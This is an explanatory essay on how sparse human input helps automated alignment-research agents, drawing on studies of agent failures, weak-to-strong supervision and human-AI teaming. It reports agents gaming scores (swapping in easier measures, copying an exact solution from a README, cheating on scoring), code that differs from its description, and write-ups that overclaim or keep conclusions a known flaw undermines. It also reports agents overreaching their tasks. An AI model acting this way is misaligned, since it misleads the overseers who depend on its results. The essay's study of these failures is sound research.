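# Where Brief Human Steering Adds Most Value in Automated Alignment Research

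## What is an automated alignment research pipeline, and what counts as sparse steering?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Researchers train models not to lie or flatter, build tests that provoke misbehaviour, look inside models for signs of hidden aims, and judge how far the results carry over to systems not yet deployed. Perhaps only 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and senior people able to supervise newcomers were scarcer than the newcomers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the resulting trade-off, in which time spent on well-specified problems leaves less for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement.

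One response is to hand the well-specified problems to AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code runner or web search. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments on its own. The research pipeline is the sequence of stages its work passes through, from choosing a problem to accepting a claim, and these stages are much the same as in a human project. Sparse steering is a small number of short human inputs to a run that is otherwise autonomous. How much ten minutes of expert time helps depends partly on what the agent is deciding when the input arrives and how serious a wrong decision would be.

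### The stages, and what a mistake costs at each

The most detailed counts of agents' mistakes come from outside alignment. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields and gave each one to eight combinations of model and agent software, with no human help. An AI judge then read all 800 runs, including code and logs, and labelled them using 45 kinds of failure that human experts had identified by reading such runs. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed with the experts fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The average run showed about sixteen kinds of failure, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged fourteen. A judge given 45 faults to look for will find many, so the relative frequencies are probably more reliable than the absolute counts.

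Someone first has to choose a problem worth a week of computing, which means deciding which misbehaviour to study and in which kind of model. Fei and colleagues gave every agent its problem, so they have no error rate for this stage. If the problem is badly chosen, every later step can go right and the answer can still be useless. The later steps will not reveal the mistake, because they only check whether the question was answered.

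The success measure, the number or observation that will count as progress, comes next. In 68% of runs, the agent replaced the measure the task called for with one that was easier to meet. In one task, agents had to learn to solve differential equations from example pairs. One agent noticed that the task's README file gave the exact solution to one of the equations. It submitted that formula, never read the training data, and got an error close to zero. A bad measure does a lot of harm because the agent spends the whole run optimising it, and a longer run only takes the agent further from what the task intended.

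At the hypothesis stage, the agent reads the literature and chooses candidate explanations or methods. The search was too limited in 55% of runs, and in 45% the agent set conditions for disproof that could not be met. Fei and colleagues distinguish between errors the agent records and hypotheses it never considers, which matters for steering. If the agent records that its own result is broken, the surrounding software can hold back the report until the agent fixes the problem. But if it never thinks of a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing to compare the first one with, so no automatic check can flag the omission. Supplying the missing hypothesis then requires a better model or an outsider who knows the field.

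Experiment design turns a hypothesis into a comparison between particular models, on particular data, with particular controls. In 53% of runs, the experiment did not test the hypothesis the agent had stated, and in 69% the agent relied on a shortcut or on a circular validation, meaning one that could hardly have failed. Alignment experiments can also go wrong in ways specific to the field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name tips off the model under test, so the data would be worthless even though the experiment would run without errors. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

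Agents look strongest at execution, the writing and running of code. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all failures in the 800 runs, and the most common one ranked 26th out of 45. More often, the code did something other than the method the agent described, which happened in 72% of runs. Such a mismatch can do much more harm than a crash, which wastes machine time, because people who read the description will trust it.

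Interpretation is the step where the agent decides what its results mean. In 78% of runs the agent drew a conclusion that its method did not support, and in 52% it reported a side effect of its own pipeline as a finding. If the agent repeats the loop many times, a wrong interpretation becomes the premise of the next experiment.

The last steps are the write-up and the decision to accept the claim. Agents overclaimed and buried negative results in 78% of runs. The most frequent failure, at 82.5%, was that the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work, wrote it down, and reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent, forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems, found that its baseline was broken. A one-line change would have fixed it, but the agent left it alone and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on it. In most sciences somebody later corrects such a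 paper, but in alignment somebody may deploy a model based on it before that happens.

An early mistake does more damage because everything after it depends on it, but a late one is often easier to find. Fei and colleagues note that the files that would expose most of these failures are already in the agent's working directory. The damage from early mistakes is a reason to spend an expert's ten minutes early, and the ease of finding late ones is a reason to spend them late, so we can't determine the best point by reasoning about the pipeline in the abstract.

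### Two systems that run most of the pipeline

The April study took on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise models that are smarter than they are, and nobody can run that experiment yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, proposed a stand-in that uses a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first train the weak model on correct answers and measure how well it does. The weak model then labels fresh examples, mistakes included, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Finally they train the strong model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak teacher and that ceiling which the student covers:

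$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling performance} - \text{weak performance}}$$

If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student trained on weak labels gets 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered about half the gap when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. They warn that a small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human supervisor, because its mistakes may not resemble a human's.

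Wen and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel. Each agent had its own sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and a broad starting research direction. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code to a common store. The correct answers stayed on a separate scoring server. Agents could send it predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Both models in the experiment were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters, so a training run took less than two hours. The agents had no prescribed workflow. In development runs, a fixed sequence of steps had made results worse because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested an idea's premise with little compute.

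The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours in total, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The comparison was uneven because the authors were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also found several ways to cheat on the scoring, and one of their best methods gave no measurable gain when the authors tried it in Anthropic's production training.

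The second system covers more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known failures, one team per failure. The list includes deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). A run begins with four further agents that search the literature and write a shared survey. Each of the five researchers then repeats a loop:

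1. It reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes a short paper on its first choice, with the motivation, the training objective and the data but no results. The system freezes this text, so the agent cannot adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.
3. A monitor, also an AI model, reads the code and rejects any method that trains on test data or copies a stronger model. A second monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
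4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes up on the forum and the leaderboard.

The loop runs for up to 48 hours, or until scores stop rising. The agents hill-climb, which means they try many methods in turn and build on those that raise a score. The score resembles the PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method closes, as a share of that gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method has to improve results on all of them to score well. A method that clearly damages general ability is disqualified regardless of its score.

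Chen and colleagues report that the share of the distance closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what it stands for). It was 41% for power seeking and 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out test, which the agents never saw during the search. In a smaller trial, one Claude model worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a slightly more capable one and brought it to 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

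For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year in AI safety each had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one, and overtook it after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues accordingly treat the result as evidence for a division of labour more than as a fair race. (Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their scores.)

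In both systems, people handled the first two stages, choosing the problem and the measure, and they worked hard to make the measure difficult to game. The agents did nearly everything from hypotheses to write-up.

### Research with a score and research without one

That split was possible because both problems are what Wen and colleagues call "outcome-gradable", meaning that a program can score the result. Much of alignment research can't be scored this way. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgement errs in a consistent direction, so that asking more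 people does not help.

They give two examples that are central to alignment. The first is deciding what a measurement means. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply about how the dangerous model would behave once released. The second is combining evidence. Ten tests that all suggest a model is honest provide little more evidence than one if they all rely on the model being unable to tell a test from real use. Misjudging how much the tests depend on each other can make the overall verdict badly wrong even when each test is sound.

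Most projects mix gradable and fuzzy work. In the August study, researchers can grade whether a method raises the deception score, but whether that score captures the deception people fear is a fuzzy question. Bowkis and colleagues add that tasks that look crisp are full of small judgement calls: an agent that hunts for misbehaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

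This distinction matters for steering because it affects how much harm a bad human suggestion can do. On an outcome-gradable task, the score soon reveals a poor idea, so it wastes only some computing time. Fuzzy tasks have no such score, so an expert who steps in to correct the agent may introduce an error that goes unnoticed.

### Kinds of human input, and how few is "sparse"

An intervention is one human input that can change what the agent does next. People rarely log interventions, so a paper that itemises them is useful even though its subject is catalysts. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for computational materials science. The system worked for about two weeks on how molecules at the surface of a copper–zinc alloy move the zinc around, and wrote the resulting manuscript itself. People could intervene only by sending a logged message or by approving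 or rejecting a proposal. The log sorts their inputs into seven kinds.

| Kind of intervention | What the person does | Times used | Example from the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | States the question, scope, constraints or resources | 1 | The research objective |
| Domain clarification | Supplies missing scientific information | 0 | |
| Local correction | Fixes a set-up, a software problem or an analysis | 3 | Stopping a restarted calculation from looping for ever |
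| Goal steering | Reorders, refines or redefines the aim | 2 | Widening the thesis to include the shape of the crystal surface |
| Method constraint | Requires a method or rules one out | 1 | A cut-off for discarding physically distorted results |
| Resolving a conflict | Settles what the agents cannot justify settling themselves | 9 | Moving computing time from a low-priority calculation to a missing control |
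| Stopping | Ends or redirects the run | 0 | |

The paper calls the sixth kind "auditor escalation", after a separate agent that checks the work. The nine cases include routine approvals. Several came at checkpoints, which are fixed points where the pipeline stops for human input. Examples are the sign-offs on the experiment plan and on the final set of claims. An approval counts as an intervention because the person could have refused.

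Four of the sixteen inputs, the local corrections and the method constraint, were technical. The system stored each as a reusable instruction, and none of those problems recurred during the run. Fei and colleagues argue that such inputs are needed only once and become negligible over later projects, leaving the other twelve as the recurring human work. That is plausible, but they have only one run, so it has not been tested on later projects. The log is also imperfect, because it lists the looping calculation as a human fix, while in the main account of the run the system traced the fault.

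The run had 16 human inputs across 13,679 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file), or one input for every 855 calls and slightly more than one a day. The paper does not report how long the inputs took. If each had taken ten minutes, they would have totaled two hours and forty minutes over two weeks, or about half a minute per hour of the run. The real figure could be several times that, since approving an experiment plan might take a moment or an afternoon of reading.

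The August study allows a firmer estimate. In runs that began with a human idea, a researcher spent up to eight hours on the idea, and five agents then worked from it for up to 48 hours each. At those maximums, that is 480 human minutes over 240 agent-hours, or two minutes per agent-hour. Chen and colleagues estimated model fees at roughly $4 per agent-hour and paid their researchers $150 an hour, so an eight-hour idea cost $1,200, more than the roughly $960 in model fees for the entire run that followed. Wen and colleagues give no figure for human time.

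On these numbers, "sparse" means one to about twenty inputs per run, and at most about two human minutes per agent-hour. A person who watched a single agent continuously would spend sixty. The ratio covers only steering, not the work people do before a run begins, which can be considerable. For every benchmark they considered, Chen and colleagues read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses by hand before letting an agent optimise against it.

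## When does a brief correction help a capable AI?

An expert who checks an agent's decision may correct an error, miss an error, leave a correct decision alone, or overturn a correct decision by mistake. Only the first helps and only the last does harm, but every check takes attention. A short formula based on these four cases estimates the value of a single intervention, and experiments on human-AI teams give some idea of what numbers to use in it.

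### The value of one intervention

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, and *L* the loss if a wrong decision stands, counted in agent-hours of wasted work. If the decision is wrong, the person corrects it with probability *d*, which saves *L*. If it is right, the person overturns it with probability *f*, and the run then carries a wrong decision that costs *L*. The attention itself costs *c*. The expected value of the intervention is

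$$V = q\,d\,L - (1-q)\,f\,L - c$$

When attention is free, *c* is zero. *L* then multiplies everything that remains, so it affects how large *V* is but not whether it is positive, and the intervention breaks even when

$$q\,d = (1-q)\,f$$

If the agent is wrong half the time, anyone who is more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one will help. If it is wrong one time in twenty, the person has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. So as agents improve, someone whose skills stay the same can go from helping to doing harm.

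Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is choosing a research direction, with *q* = 0.4, *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *L* = 100 agent-hours. Corrections save 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 agent-hours and mistaken overturnings lose 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6, for a net gain of 14 before counting the expert's time. Now suppose the expert decides whether to approve a piece of the agent's code, with *q* = 0.05, *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 and *L* = 10. Corrections save 0.25 agent-hours and mistaken overturnings lose 0.475, for a net loss of 0.225 even before counting the expert's time. About 62 such approval decisions would cancel the gain from the advice on direction.

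Chen and colleagues' study prices a researcher's time at $150 an hour and an agent-hour at about $4, so ten minutes of expert time costs as much as 6.25 agent-hours. If the advice on direction took ten minutes, it would still yield a net gain of 7.75 agent-hours, and it would break even at about 22 minutes. One minute of approving the code would cost 0.6 agent-hours, which is more than all the corrections gain.

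Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, derive much the same threshold from a buyer's point of view. They work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, and they calculate that human help pays once the value of a job exceeds the extra cost of the help divided by the extra chance of success. In the notation used here, that is

$$L > \frac{c}{q\,d - (1-q)\,f}$$

High stakes can therefore justify substantial human attention, but only if the person does more good than harm. In the code example, the denominator is negative, so no value of *L* makes the approval worthwhile.

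Yi and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives a rough figure for *d*. They gave 322 simple freelance jobs to agents built on three 2025 models, and experienced freelancers graded the results against a checklist. When a job failed, the agent got the freelancer's written comments and tried again. After one round of comments, between 18% and 23% of the failed jobs passed, depending on the model. Only failed jobs went back, so *q* was 1 and nobody could spoil a good result, which makes this pass rate an estimate of *d*. The estimate is probably a little high, because some jobs might have passed on a second try without comments. The models are also old by now. Still, the result suggests that the 0.5 in the worked example may be too high, even for an expert who already knows that something is wrong.

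The formula simplifies by using the same *L* for an error the person misses and an error the person introduces. The two values can differ a good deal, for instance when an automatic score soon shows that the person's suggestion was bad.

### Visible and silent errors

*L* depends largely on what happens later in the run. Let *t* be the chance that a later test catches the error, *r* the cost of repairing it at that point, and *S* the loss if nobody ever notices. Then

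$$L = t\,r + (1-t)\,S$$

Suppose a bug takes half an agent-hour to repair and would spoil 100 agent-hours of work if it stayed hidden. If it makes the program crash, *t* might be 0.99, and *L* comes to about 1.5 agent-hours. If the program runs normally but trains on the wrong data, *t* might be 0.1, and *L* comes to about 90 agent-hours, sixty times as much. Silent errors also seem to be the more common kind in agents' research, judging by the runs Fei and colleagues examined.

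People are poor at finding silent errors, which weakens this argument for having experts hunt for them. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed with no visible sign. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and remained confident when they did. Professional habits can make this worse. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found developers treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, which brings *d* close to zero for any error the tests don't cover.

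So *d* tends to be low where *L* is high. A person who looks quickly at the agent's output mostly catches errors that the next test run would have caught anyway. To catch errors with high *L*, the person needs information that isn't in the output, such as knowledge of the field or the result of an independent check.

For *Atria Dawn* (2026), researchers asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task they had done with an agent. Of 588 such difficulties, people resolved 76% by intervening, and the agent recovered from 23% without help. People mostly helped by providing information. In 35% of cases they added context or clarified what they wanted, and in another 35% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method. They took over the work in fewer than 1%. Since these are recollections, and nobody reran the tasks without the help, they are more reliable evidence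 of what kind of help people gave than of how much it helped.

The agent also has to be able to use the correction. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did best when the user gave concrete feedback on a piece of work, and worse when the user interrupted halfway with a change that required a new plan. They were better at bounded edits than at keeping track of what they had already done and revising the plan to fit it. In the formula, *d* therefore has to cover both the person spotting the error and the agent acting on the correction without breaking something else.

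### What human-AI teams did before agents

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and teams of the two. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI in them was far weaker than today's, so the results describe an earlier period, but they cover a wider range than any single experiment. The pooled measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

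Human-AI teams did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, someone who cared only about the measured result should therefore have used the better one alone. The loss may already have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023.

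Results varied widely between tasks. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.27). When participants created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams did better than that baseline (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effects the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Relative ability mattered more than the type of task. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

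One research group used the same set-up for several tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's advice they scored 69% on the reviews, four points below the AI, and 90% on the birds, 17 points above it. The AI's error rate, *q*, was 0.27 in both tasks, so the whole difference in gains over the AI came from *d* and *f*. A gain of 17 points means that people fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. That judgement matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro's team analysed.

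If this is right, an expert should generally not intervene at stages where the agent is already better than they are, even though it still makes mistakes there. Whether a correction helps depends on both how often the agent errs and whether that particular expert can tell which of its decisions are wrong.

### Newer models and expert participants

Better models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the data. By late October they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others never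 measured the AI alone. Teams did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only weak support for steering over joint decision-making, because it is one of many exploratory comparisons.

The experiments with expert participants are mostly medical. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access must have rejected many of the model's correct answers or failed to elicit them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the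 model alone, though the evidence was too limited to say much about the size of any effect.

Some human–AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone, which researchers call complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional planning algorithm passed its recommendation to a language model, and a person then decided how much stock to order. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of the person-only and AI-only set-ups. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and models make different errors that partly cancel out. Complementarity is possible even when the AI is better on average, provided the person is right about enough of the cases the AI gets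 wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured complementarity on tasks close to alignment work, such as recognising deception by a model or an unsafe plan by an agent. They collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 non-experts on the survey site Prolific and took the most common answer of three raters for each question. Their data are enough to fill in the formula. If the raters' answer always replaced the model's, *d* would be the share of the model's errors that the raters fix, and *f* would be the share of its correct answers that they replace with wrong ones.

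Some raters worked unaided and others had AI help. One kind of help showed them three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, with reasons. The other used Google's Gemini to split the question into parts and fill in the ones it was confident about. The table gives the balance for each, with some entries calculated from the published percentages. The last three columns are in percentage points of accuracy.

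| Model and form of help | *q* | *d* | *f* | Gain, *q·d* | Loss, (1−*q*)·*f* | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, raters unaided | 35% | 37% | 24% | 12.7 | 15.5 | −2.8 |
| Sonnet, three candidate answers | 35% | 21% | 16% | 7.1 | 10.7 | −3.6 |
| Gemini, raters unaided | 37% | 36% | 22% | 13.2 | 14.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemini, parts filled in | 37% | 22% | 11% | 8.0 | 6.9 | +1.1 |

Unaided raters fixed more than a third of the models' errors and still did slightly more harm than good, because the models were right more often than they were wrong. Both kinds of help made people agree with the model more, so they spoiled fewer good answers but also fixed far fewer bad ones. With Gemini's parts filled in, the balance even turned positive. This is where using a single *L* misleads. Missing an unsafe plan is usually worse than rejecting a safe one, and on detailed unsafe plans the raters' accuracy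 fell from 90% unaided to 81% with candidate answers and 85% with parts filled in. Weighted by the damage, the help could easily have made things worse. (Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison between conditions does not prove that the help caused the change.)

A selector that always picked the right answer when either source had it would have scored 78% with Sonnet, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried automatic ways of choosing between the two answers in 260 configurations, but on average even the best of them did 0.3 points worse than using the better single source.

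In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success on a narrower task, checking whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A checking model with web search was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters, so using the human vote for every sentence would have lowered accuracy by about seven points. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using human votes for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters were the same throughout, but the model's error rate, *q*, was about 0.12 across the whole set and 0.40 on the sentences that went to them.

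Both the older and newer experiments show that giving a person the final say over everything a stronger AI does tends to lower the quality of the result, but that people can still help in some cases. Selecting those cases is difficult and often fails.

### Over-reliance and reflexive approval

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. It lowers *d*, and expertise only partly protects against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of the images correctly, down from 80%. Very experienced radiologists fell from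 82% to 46%. Real products may err less often than this simulated one, but wrong suggestions misled even experts on images they normally read well.

Reflexive approval is a cruder problem, in which the person clicks "yes" without really checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, where people become so used to confirmation prompts that they stop scrutinising them. In an experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants using ordinary permission prompts approved 40% of the actions in which an agent tried to do more than its task required. That is a *d* of 0.6 at best, even though the prompts showed them the actions directly. Each extra checkpoint also gives the expert another chance to overturn something that was fine. This may partly explain why approval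 at every stage did worse than six targeted inputs in an experiment on research agents.

Experienced users let agents act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often, according to Anthropic usage data cited in the Singapore Consensus. This use of attention seems closer to what the formula implies than frequent approvals would be, although the data do not show whether the interruptions improved the work.

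Many researchers reply that over-reliance comes from the interface or poor training, both of which can be fixed. The best evidence is a second part of Jain and colleagues' study, which showed raters the checking model's output in various forms and separated the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. When raters saw the model's verdict and reasoning, they did better if it was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the model was right and did not fall when it was wrong. Adding this kind of help to the 280 low-confidence sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study.

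Other fixes have a mixed record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Attempts to improve this worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they provide little evidence about how specialists would respond. People can also write permission rules in advance so that fewer prompts reach them, but in the overreach experiment's initial randomised sample, this blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than ordinary prompts did. According to the research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026), making people stop and think before they accept an answer can reduce over-reliance, but people tend to like such systems less. This may make the systems hard to keep in use.

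Training has a similarly uneven record. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from a model when they have had AI training or use it within a collaborative workflow. Yet faulty advice still misled trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them then received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

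An interface that helps at first may stop helping. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after more practice, the raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75% to 83%. The evidence-only display no longer helped them, and they now did worse with the display of verdicts and confidence scores than with no help at all. Shi and colleagues suggest another remedy, asking for the person's own judgement before showing the model's answer. They have not tested it, but trying it with a research agent would take little effort. The expert would look at the plots and a few raw outputs, write down what they seem to show, and only then read the agent's conclusion.

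## What happens when the same advice is given at different stages?

An ideal test of timing would give an agent the same advice at different points in the same project and compare the results. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system takes a research idea to a finished paper in 23 stages, which include surveying the literature, forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. They tested it on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human input, from none to input at every stage. The inputs were scripted interventions, which means someone wrote the expert's advice beforehand and the software inserted it at set stages.

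### Seven schedules on ten topics

The main comparison concerns six stages. Three come before the experiments: screening the literature (stage 5), generating hypotheses (8) and designing the experiment (9). The other three come after: analysing the results (14), drafting the paper (17) and the final quality check (20). One schedule gives advice at all six stages, another only at the first three, and another only at the last three. Schedules that share a stage give the same advice there.

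Each finished paper got an automatic score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance. Some runs never produced a valid paper. Liu and colleagues exclude those runs from their acceptance rates, but the last column counts them as failures.

| Schedule | Stages with advice | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
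| No input | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Three checkpoints | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Six targeted stages | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
| Early stages only | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late stages only | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input at a few important decisions works better than either full autonomy or constant oversight. On topics where both schedules produced a paper, papers with six targeted inputs scored 3.21 points higher than those with no input and 2.16 points higher than those with input at every stage.

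Putting the failed runs back changes part of this picture. Late advice appears to beat early advice by 50% to 37.5%, but each produced three accepted papers from ten topics. The lead of six stages over every stage also shrinks. If an invalid run gets the lowest possible score of 1, the means become 6.02 and 5.19, a gap of 0.83 instead of 2.08. Early-only, late-only and no input then all fall between 3.4 and 3.7. (Treating an invalid run as no worse than a rejected paper is a choice that suits someone who wants usable papers. Someone worried about false claims might prefer the run that stops.)

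### Why early and late advice may depend on each other

Early advice alone and late advice alone each added one accepted paper to the no-input total, while the two together added five. Liu and colleagues say this is because the two kinds of advice fix different faults. Early advice makes the experiment feasible, late advice keeps the paper's claims in line with what the experiment measured, and a good paper needs both.

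Their example of early advice involves an experiment with a factorial design, which tests every combination of several settings. The agent had planned 240 combinations. The scripted advice cut them to 60 and specified which statistical tests to use. The system's sandbox stops an experiment after five to ten minutes by default. With a ten-minute limit, 240 combinations would get 2.5 seconds each, while 60 would get ten. An overambitious design can leave most of its conditions unfinished, with nothing to report in the writing stages. Late advice can't fix that without sending the run back to the start.

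The other case concerns cross-validation, a family of methods that estimate how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly hiding part of the data during training. The topic was which variant works best when data are scarce. With no human input, the agent compared eight variants and found zero bias and zero variance for all of them. Eight different methods should not give identical results, so the experiment had almost certainly failed to distinguish them. The agent wrote the paper anyway, and it scored 4.0. The paper passed the system's check for invented numbers because the zeros were real entries in the logs.

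In the six-stage version, the advice was to check that the variants gave different results, that the slowest one would fit the time budget, and that everything claimed in the paper was in the logs. In this run, the system compared nine procedures, found differences between them, and described the result as exploratory. The run scored 8.0.

The case is a clear example of a silent error, but it's weaker evidence that an expert was needed. The software flagged the identical conditions in the no-input run, but the run continued. A rule that halts the pipeline on that warning would have stopped it without any expert time. Before each experiment, several agents with assigned roles also debated the hypotheses. In the advised run, one agent questioned whether the design could detect meaningful differences, while in the other run the agents let the problem pass. Some of the four-point gap may come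 from chance differences between the debates.

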